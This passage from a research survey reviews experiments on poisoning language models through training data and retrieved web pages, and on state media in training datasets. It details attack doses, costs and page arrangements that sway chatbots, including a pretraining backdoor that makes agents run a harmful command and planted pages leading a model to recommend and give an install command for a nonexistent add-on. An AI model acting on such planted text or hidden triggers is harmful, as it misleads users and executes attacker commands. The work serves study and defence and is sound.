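After a model was told to improve the English in poisoned documents, gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger phrase for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%. A plain claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because improving the English does not require removing a fluent sentence, whether or not it is true.

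This result weakens the case for using the 250-document study to measure the danger of propaganda. The backdoor in that study takes very little text to install, but rewriting would destroy nearly all of it. An ordinary false claim seems to need far more text, but it survives rewriting about two times in three. The test used a single rewriting instruction, so other methods may preserve more or less of the planted text.

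### How much of the effect lasts

Graf and colleagues trained their own model to see whether comments that reach the training data change a model. They took three pairs of rival companies from Zhang and colleagues (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that all favoured the same company, using 40 in training and keeping 20 for the test. In the test, they compared two answers that were identical except for swapped company names and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

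The table gives the change in that score, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the planted text moved models of every size by about the same amount. Post-training contained nothing about the planted preferences, yet it removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The effect that remained in the largest model may be little more than noise, because a tenth of the planted text left an effect of 3.3 points after post-training, slightly more than the full amount did, and each rivalry had only 20 test questions.

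The format of the planted text also mattered. The figures in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Labelling the lines "Q" and "A" instead reduced the effect in the largest model to 2.2 points. With no labels, the effect disappeared (−0.3 points). Most propaganda on the web is unlabelled prose, so the last result is the most relevant to operations like the Pravda network.

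The amount of text is also far greater than 250 documents. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 52 million tokens, or around a million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. Their lowest rate, 0.001%, or about 10,000 comments, still moved that model by 11.2 points before post-training. If the inclusion estimate is right, an attacker would have to post roughly 250,000 comments to get that many included. At Musser's estimate of less than three cents for a machine-written post, writing them would cost under $7,500. But after post-training, this dose left a shift of only 2.3 points, which is hard to tell from zero.

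Other studies found that poisoning lasted better. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, planted preferences persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the effect did not clearly depend on model size. They tested 100 comparisons instead of three, planted only conversations, and used a different post-training recipe. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and nobody has repeated one study with the other's settings.

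A later experiment found the opposite trend to Graf and colleagues. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of models that they then turned into agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it survived entirely clean post-training and became more effective as models grew. With one type of trigger, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test requests at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With another type, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

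These results may be compatible. Clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so nothing in it trains the model to respond to the trigger differently. It probably contains many even-handed answers to questions about which of two things is better, and a larger model may apply that even-handedness more widely. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, post-training is a much better defence against planted opinions than against backdoors. Hu and colleagues leave open whether anything more complicated than a memorised string would persist equally well. A political slant is much more complicated, because it has to show up in thousands of differently worded answers.

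### The gap between these models and commercial ones

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not turn it into an assistant. The largest that went through both poisoned pretraining and post-training had 7 billion, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on only about 5% of the text in a full Olmo run. The effects of model size differ too much between studies to predict with any confidence what would happen in commercial systems. Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that planted preferences would almost vanish in a large model, while Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable to backdoors as their small ones.

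The length of training may matter as much as model size. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text damaged the general quality of small models, and found that sensitivity changed with both model size and how far training had progressed. They did not plant claims, but their result gives reason not to assume that a short training run predicts a long one. Developers now tend to finish pretraining with a stage that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that its effect on poison is unknown.

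Graf and colleagues used only example conversations and safety data for post-training, which is less than commercial developers use. Olmo 3's developers added two further stages, and the largest companies may do more. More post-training would probably weaken a planted preference further. The inclusion estimate is just as uncertain for these companies, because it is based only on Olmo 3's filters. A developer that removed comment sections before training, as Graf and colleagues suggest, would block this method almost entirely.

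The tests of planted preferences also don't measure the replies that users see. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two prepared answers. A model can slightly favour Boeing by this measure and still reply that both companies make good aircraft. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may not rely on the preference. Brands are also a less contentious substitute for political topics, although other researchers have given a model further training on Chinese state news.

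Developers could find out much more than outsiders can. Zhang and colleagues proposed that companies put harmless backdoors into their own full-scale training runs, at several doses, and check which remain when training ends. To study propaganda, a more useful test would be to plant two harmless false claims with no trigger, one about an obscure village, such as the wrong founding date, and one about a place that thousands of pages describe. Comparing the two would show how well competing text protects a model of commercial size.

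## Experiments that plant text in what a chatbot retrieves

In retrieval, a planted page competes only with the few other documents that the search system passes to the model, rather than with the trillions of tokens used in training. Retrieval is also much easier to test. Researchers can add a false document to the search results, ask a question, and compare the answer with the one the same model gives from clean results. The test costs little enough to run on commercial models.

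### Getting selected and changing the answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a model answer from retrieved documents. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that planted text must meet to change the model's answer. The system must retrieve the text for the question, and the text must be convincing enough that a model reading it alone gives the answer the attacker wants. Text that convincing should also be more likely to sway the model when it appears alongside other texts.

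The team used collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection, they took 100 factual questions, such as when Apple released the iPhone SE. They chose a wrong answer to each question and added five short texts supporting it to the collection. The system retrieved five texts per question, and the model had to answer from them. Across eight models, the system gave the chosen wrong answer 88% to 99% of the time.

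Although only five texts were planted among millions, they took between 89% and 100% of the five places in the results, so the model usually received little else. A test on the smallest collection also examined the two conditions separately. Texts that only matched the question took every place but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time. Texts that stated the wrong answer, with nothing added to match the question, took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time.

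Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. The wrong answer appeared 48% of the time with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four, and 100% with all five. This seems to conflict with *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which claims that the method works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. Both may be right, because an unplanted text can match a question without answering it. When one of the five texts is planted, it may be that only one of the other four, or none, contains the correct answer.

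The models included PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Even then, a system that could search several times before answering gave the wrong answer less often, 52% to 72% of the time.

### Taking up more of the answer

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) asked how a website owner could get more attention from an AI search engine, and coined the term "generative engine optimization". They collected 10,000 queries with the top five Google results for each, and had GPT-3.5-turbo, now obsolete, write the answers. For each of 1,000 test queries, they rewrote one of the five pages and measured its visibility as the share of the answer's words credited to it, giving extra weight to early sentences.

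An unchanged page had a visibility of 19.3%, about what one of five pages would get by chance. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2% and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, while stuffing the page with search keywords lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. These figures do not show that anyone could make the engine say something false, because a page can supply more of an answer's words without changing the answer's conclusion.

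Later work has been less encouraging for the agencies that sell this service. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested such rewriting on question answering and product recommendation and found most methods largely ineffective. Moving a page higher among the documents given to the model worked significantly better, and the gains from rewriting shrank as more publishers did it. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most studies of rewriting keep the set of retrieved documents fixed. They therefore test the effect of rewriting on pages that have already been retrieved, and don't test whether it helps a page get retrieved, which is harder.

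### Newer models with real search results

*SafeSearch* (2025) tested AI search systems by adding one unreliable, machine-written website to real search results. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, the test covered 300 cases and the worst system failed in 90.5% of them. Misinformation that was hard to verify did the most damage. The survey also describes agents that run further searches based on what they find. A single planted page often had little effect on these agents, but attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every search.

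In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of models. They wrote 44 questions asking for a product or service in health, finance, law or consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the ten Google results with pages promoting a particular brand. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended that brand. Across six kinds of manipulation, the success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash.

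Instructions hidden in a page succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. A single page made to look like a respectable institution's succeeded in 14.2% of tests, and three pages of different kinds that agreed with each other succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective arrangement was an institutional page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both, which succeeded in 37.2%. Models seem to have learned to ignore instructions from unknown sources much better than they ignore evidence from those sources, which is the form propaganda usually takes.

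Planted text doesn't have to be false either. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, planted documents that were accurate, and so would pass a fact-check, but answered a slightly different question from the user's. Across 12 pairings of a model with a question set, the models' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3.

### When copies look like confirmation

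Editors treat ten reprints of one news agency story as a single source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not know the truth, and presented each claim in one or more news reports. The table shows how often each model judged the claims true.

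| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

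Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models, accepted far more claims when the same text appeared under three outlets' names, and a note that the reports were copies made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled copies best. With the note, it rejected or declined to confirm every claim. Without the note, it accepted all 80 claims when the three reports used different words, and a propagandist can easily vary the wording and won't attach a note.

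When the number of copies rose to ten, acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. Phi4's rate fell partly because the model sometimes ran out of space before giving a verdict.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on Gemini 3 Flash. Repeating the same institutional source up to three times made little difference, but when the planted pages looked like separate sources, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. This suggests that eleven differently named websites, like those Clock Tower X built for Israel, may influence a chatbot more than many copies under one recognisable name.

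A source's reputation seems to matter less than agreement among texts. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models equally plausible but conflicting facts from different kinds of source. Models preferred facts from institutions, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. When Metales and colleagues attributed their three copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance did not rise in any model, and in phi4 it fell from 90% to 55%.

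In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. If a planted story gets into that system, other outlets may republish it and appear to confirm it, with no further effort from whoever planted it.

### What the model already knows

Prior knowledge protected models much better than the wording of their sources did. Metales and colleagues also tested false versions of facts that the models probably knew. Given three copies, phi4 accepted 24% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16%, compared with 90% and 76% for the invented people. But the same models accepted only 20% and 11% of genuine changes to known facts, so a model that relies on what it learned in training resists propaganda about recent events partly because it also resists accurate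 news.

Prior knowledge may also explain why GPT-5.4-mini almost never recommended the planted brands in tests by Chen and colleagues. It searched very little, apparently relying on what it had learned in training. The team then asked instead about add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent program, and planted three pages praising an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten tests and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but in eight of ten tests with no planted pages, it also wrongly denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine.

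Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, invented four small internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. The models could search and read without limit. When the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models' confidence stayed high, and they barely searched more. GPT-5 made 6.6 searches and page visits per question, up from 6.5. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

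This is the most alarming recent result, but the experiment's design favoured the false article. No honest document contained the complete answer, so a model had to combine several to find it, while the false article was written for the question's topic. The researchers suspect that models rely on whatever ranks first, but they tested the false article only in the top position. Chen and colleagues moved three planted pages to the top, middle and bottom of the results and found no significant difference. Once a model has a page, what the page says about the question may matter more than where it ranks.

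### Ten documents

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a small country's election commission destroyed ballots, and the chatbot retrieves ten pages. No experiment has tested this question, but a few have tested conditions similar to one, three or six of those ten pages being planted.

| Planted pages | Closest experiment | Planted answer given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 39% |
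| 1 of 10 | Chen and colleagues, 13 models, one institutional page | 14% |
| 3 of 10 | Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 77% |
| 3 of 10 | Chen and colleagues, 13 models, three agreeing pages | 25% |
| 6 of 10 | Zou and colleagues, PaLM 2, three of five texts | 84% |

If one of the ten pages a chatbot retrieves is planted, most chatbots would probably answer from the other nine, although a susceptible one might repeat the planted allegation about two times in five. If three of the ten are planted and seem independent of each other, that chatbot could repeat the allegation most of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the planted answer in these tests, so the choice of model can matter more than the number of planted pages.

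Six planted pages are a majority, and the nearest figure for that case is 84%. It comes from a 2023 model that had to answer trivia questions from the texts it received, so a current chatbot may well do better. A chatbot may also be more careful about accusing officials of a crime than about recommending a product.

The content of the honest pages matters as much as their number. If all nine describe how the commission works and none mentions destroyed ballots, the planted page is the only direct answer. If three of them report that observers inspected the ballots and found them intact, the chatbot also has direct answers that contradict the planted page.

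### From the laboratory to the live web

Every percentage in that table applies only when the planted pages have already reached the model. If only one in ten people who asked the question got the planted page in their results, a 39% success rate would fall to about 4% of all answers. To reach the model, a planted page has to outrank established sites and get past the search companies' spam filters. Experimenters skip both steps when they insert the pages themselves.

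In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested both whether chatbots searching the live web would select a planted page and whether it would influence their answers. They made up 56 harmless topics, such as small aircraft always being red, published one page about each, and waited 25 days. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, including those that only listed a link to it.

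Where the page was published made the biggest difference. Pages on an established website appeared in 56% of answers, compared with 29% for pages on new sites that the team had submitted to Google. Pages on new sites that nobody had submitted appeared in none of 135 answers. Adding statistics, citations and other features that are supposed to make AI systems more likely to use a page made no detectable difference, which fits the doubts raised in *C-SEO Bench*.

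An answer can repeat planted content without presenting it as true. Of the 149 answers that used or cited the planted content, 40 carried a warning, for example that the claim was unverified. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, had no warning. Among the answers that used or cited the content, 41% of those to sceptical questions carried a warning, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. Sceptical questions were not reliably less likely than neutral ones to get an answer that used or cited the planted content.

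Even 22% would be too high an estimate for most political subjects. Each question contained the invented term or claim, as if someone had already persuaded the user to look it up, and almost nothing else on the web addressed it. When the team attached one invented claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, the page making that claim appeared in only one of nine answers. Loaded questions about conspiracies also had a lower success rate than the other kinds, perhaps because they made the chatbots more cautious. Since the pages were harmless, people had little reason to report them or remove them from search results.

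On obscure topics, a real campaign could do better than these experiments suggest. Guerra and colleagues published only one page per topic, so they regard their result as a lower bound. A campaign could publish several differently worded pages on sites that look unrelated, which raised success most in the tests on Gemini. It could release them when a story breaks, since pages tied to recent events did best on the live web. It could also tell people what to search for, since ChatGPT's rate rose from 29% to 39% when the team added more of a planted page's own vocabulary to the questions.

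Chatbots may also read less than these experiments gave them. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search-connected models often answer from the short extracts in search results without opening the pages, so a misleading extract could pass into an answer unchecked. Chen and colleagues' misleading extracts succeeded only 1.2% of the time, but their system usually also supplied the page's text, which did not support the extract.

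A count of successes can also miss smaller changes. In the tests with an institutional page, a review and a forum post, Chen and colleagues found that 15% of the answers that did not recommend the planted brand had still moved noticeably towards it. All the search results were in English, so the planted pages may have faced more competition than they would in a less widely used language.

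## State-controlled text found in training data

Nobody outside the AI companies knows everything that commercial models were trained on, but researchers can search public datasets built from Common Crawl for state-controlled text, then test whether finished models have learned it. Most of this text is ordinary state news and propaganda written for human readers.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) describes six linked studies. Five concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

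### Searching a Chinese dataset

The team started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first contains 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022 from scripts the central government supplied. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. They compared both with the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from cleaned Common Crawl text.

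A program looked for five-word sequences shared by a CulturaX document and a state article, and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Even among those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying and the other judged that 95% did.

By this measure 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched a state article. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

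Most of these documents share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all such sites would still miss most of the matches. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. A match also doesn't show whether a page supports the state's position, since a critic's page that quoted a long official statement would count too.

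Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in a typical training set than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares pages anywhere on the web that share text with state articles to pages on Wikipedia's own site, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state articles, 0.13% of documents matched. By that measure, the state text is about 12 times as common, which is still a large gap for two collections of similar size.

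### Testing what models remember

Finding text in a public dataset shows that developers could have trained on it, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic did. Researchers use memorisation tests to find out whether they did. If a model can finish a distinctive passage from its opening words, it has very probably trained on that passage or something close to it.

Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state collections and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant changing fewer than 40% of the characters. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases, some of which were standard notices that a website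 does not necessarily endorse the articles it reposts.

Many of the state phrases were slogans, such as calls to be guided by Xi's thought and to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". A model could learn these from company notices or school essays without training on any state newspaper. The team therefore ran a harder test with three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles, each printed by at least 30 newspapers on the same day. Between them, the five models completed 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of them.

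Some of these completions are weaker evidence than others. One article about a spacecraft launch contains the same caption twice, so a model could have copied the ending from the prompt. Xi's message of condolence after the 2020 explosion in Beirut follows a formula he also used for other disasters. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all completed a 2015 report of an interest-rate cut with the correct new rates, which they could hardly have guessed. They must have trained on some account of that cut, and their wording was close to that of the scripted report.

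For its April 2026 audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the post-training that tends to hide memorised text. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that promoted a false story about American-Ukrainian biological laboratories. The model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

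The same test failed on a website belonging to Doppelgänger, the Social Design Agency's campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concluded that models do not necessarily train on archived text. This is probably true, because developers filter what they use, but the failed test is weak evidence for it. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, and they are more likely to reproduce text that was repeated. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters. Llama may have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages that each appeared once or twice, and still be unable to reproduce any of them.

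Archived pages may also contain no text for a model to learn from. Common Crawl archived some pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, without their text because a script loads it. A simple count of web addresses would still include these pages. Press releases on the firms' sites did not depend on scripts, and DFRLab got Llama to reproduce one almost word for word. The release advertised a documentary about the Iraq War by CGTN, China's international state broadcaster.

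The Pravda network is harder to assess. Common Crawl held 37 pages from its English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether Llama had memorised them, because that model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Olmo 3's developers kept roughly one in eighty of the documents they started with. If they kept the Pravda pages at the same rate, about 500 would remain. The number could perhaps be twice that, because some of the filtering removed only pages that weren't in English. This is a rough guess, since the network's many copies would lower the number.

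A model that can recite the RT article does not necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks about laboratories in Ukraine. It may also have trained on articles debunking the story, and post-training may affect which version it gives. DFRLab did not ask Llama about the laboratories.

### Whether state text changes answers

To test this directly, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model previously trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 more documents. They trained one version on scripted state news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers covering similar topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web text without the state articles. They then gave every version the same post-training in English.

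The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and had GPT-4o judge whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model's answer was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text both answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted state news answered that it is not and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news answered that China "is a democratic country".

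This is good evidence that state text can cause a slant, and that scripted articles cause a larger one than other state news about similar events. It does not show how much state text has affected ChatGPT or Claude. There was little other Chinese text to dilute the added documents, and the model was trained on them last, which gives them more influence than earlier documents. The 80% figure is how often the new answer was more favourable, even if only slightly. The slant survived post-training better than most of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, but English post-training may do little to correct answers in Chinese.

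The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean. Japanese and Korean share fewer written tokens with simplified Chinese. The team reasoned that if commercial models had learned from the same kind of material, they should also be more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to 70 questions about China. Both answers were translated into the same language so that the assistants could not tell which was which. They picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. With other models as judges, the rate for China was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

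The pattern also appeared with questions that real people had asked, including 822 Chinese prompts to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The team found that about half of Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work, while only 30% sought information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore reach people who have never used a chatbot, through text that appears under another person's name.

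These comparisons cannot isolate state media as the cause. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China for their own reasons, and companies may post-train their models differently in each language. English is not a neutral standard either, since much of the English text about China comes from rival countries, so a difference between two answers does not show which is more accurate.

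### Comparing 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the slant, the slant should appear in other countries with controlled media but not in countries with a free press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. For each country, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models about 134 questions on its leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language.

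In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical.

The pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China instead, so it cannot be explained by a language making every answer sound more positive. It persisted when they used Spanish instead of English as the comparison. The sample also includes Estonian and Icelandic, which are small languages from countries with a free press, so blander answers in small languages do not explain the pattern either. However, press freedom goes along with many other features of a country. People who fear punishment may praise the government online without being told what to write, and a model would learn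 from that text as well.

Review took almost a year and a half, and all these models were old by the time *Nature* published the paper, so the team repeated three of the studies on models available in spring 2026. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

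The rerun changed the method in ways that might affect the results. According to *Cross-National Audit*, a page on the project's website, the team left out the questions each model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the remaining questions differed from model to model.

Messing also reports that newer models complete memorised state phrases far more often. Some of that increase may come from changes to the test. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, explains that the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much, and counted a match anywhere in the reply. The older models' replies came from the original, shorter test. Comparisons within each model are more reliable, and they show that the models still completed state phrases at least as often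 as ordinary web text.

Training data produces a much smaller slant than a developer can produce directly. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, with GPT-4o, R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. In the rerun, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both Chinese and English.

### State media around the world

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset to show how common state media are in other languages. It counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets whose content a government controls. The dataset contains 118 million articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets made from Common Crawl. About half are repeat captures of the same pages, which the researchers kept because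 developers may train on them too.

Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent state media shrank as a share of all English pages. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues think state media's overall share shrank because the rest of the web grew and because news publishers, especially independent ones, blocked crawlers. They also attribute a sharp rise in controlled outlets' share of state media pages in 2024 to this blocking.

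The 93% also depends on how outlets are classified. The team applied 2025 classifications to every year. These count Voice of America and other broadcasters funded by the US government as state-controlled, although they had been classified as independent until then. With the 2022 classifications, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

The shares are much higher in some smaller languages.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | From state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
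|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share does not necessarily indicate propaganda. In Māori and Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, the entire share comes from independent broadcasters. The Uyghur figure is also uncertain, because the outlets behind the other 41.5% of those pages have no label. Controlled outlets supply at least a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the dataset.

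Smaller languages are more exposed mainly because there is so little other text in them. Adding 1% to the Uyghur collection would take about 1,700 pages, roughly what the five newest Pravda sites published in a day in 2023, compared with more than six million pages for the Chinese collection. The pages would still have to get through crawling and filtering, but a government that publishes every day in a small language can become one of the main sources of text in that language without trying to reach an AI system. If it also censors its critics, the text that might have contradicted it never appears.

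The 0.2% figure for Chinese is compatible with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted shared text wherever it appeared. State wording may also spread to other sites in Uyghur or Belarusian, in which case the table understates its share in those languages.

Governments can reach foreign readers by publishing in English, but some publish far more than others. For a case study, Li and colleagues collected 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles covered events around the world, such as the Libyan civil war and Edward Snowden's asylum, while the Ukrainian ones mostly covered Ukraine. Of the 1,476 topics the researchers identified, more than 1,100 appeared only in the Russian articles. The two sides also described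 Crimea differently. A Russian article said the peninsula had "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said Russia had annexed it.

### Answers drawn from retrieved state media

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves these state media articles and answers from them. Their 720 questions asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. Some tests used only articles from the country whose language the question was in, and others used articles from all the claimants.

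One measure was how often answers agreed with Wikipedia about who controls the territory, compared between the controlling country's language and the other claimants' languages. When the system retrieved only one country's English-language articles, the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the others. People asking about the same territory in different languages would often have been told that it belonged to different countries.

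The country's articles in its own language had a weaker effect than its articles in English. The English articles may be more one-sided because they are meant for foreigners, or claims in English may influence models more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Mixing the claimants' articles made answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. In English, answers based on the mixed articles agreed with Wikipedia least often. Across all tests with state media, agreement fell in 8 of 16 cases and rose in 2. When the system retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 cases.

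The most capable of the four models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so newer systems may weigh such sources better. The experiment also gave the models only state media, whereas a live search would usually find other sources. This setup is most realistic for languages like Uyghur or Turkmen, where a search may find little else on a political question.

### Whether governments were aiming at AI

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found was probably indirect and unintentional. They write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence language models in the past. The dates support this view. Officials scripted the articles to influence newspaper readers, and Chinese newspapers published them between 2012 and 2022. ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that period.

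Institutions with no propaganda aims can influence models in the same way. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies affect models' answers. They expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers abroad. Both health ministries and propaganda departments can meet these conditions without thinking about AI.

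The researchers expect governments to try to influence AI training data in future, if they have not already started, and their results give officials a reason to do so. A state that wants favourable answers in its own language may need to do little more than keep publishing, leave its sites open to crawlers and silence its critics. Many states did this before chatbots existed, so a deliberate effort to influence AI might be hard to distinguish in the data from existing practices.

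The history of the English pages does not suggest a campaign aimed at chatbots either. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and the sharp change in 2024 happened mainly because independent publishers withdrew. Even the jump from 37 Pravda pages to 40,000 happened partly because Common Crawl's program began archiving the site much faster in November 2024. DFRLab thinks the program had probably started to rate the address as more valuable.

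## Tests that ask chatbots about known false claims

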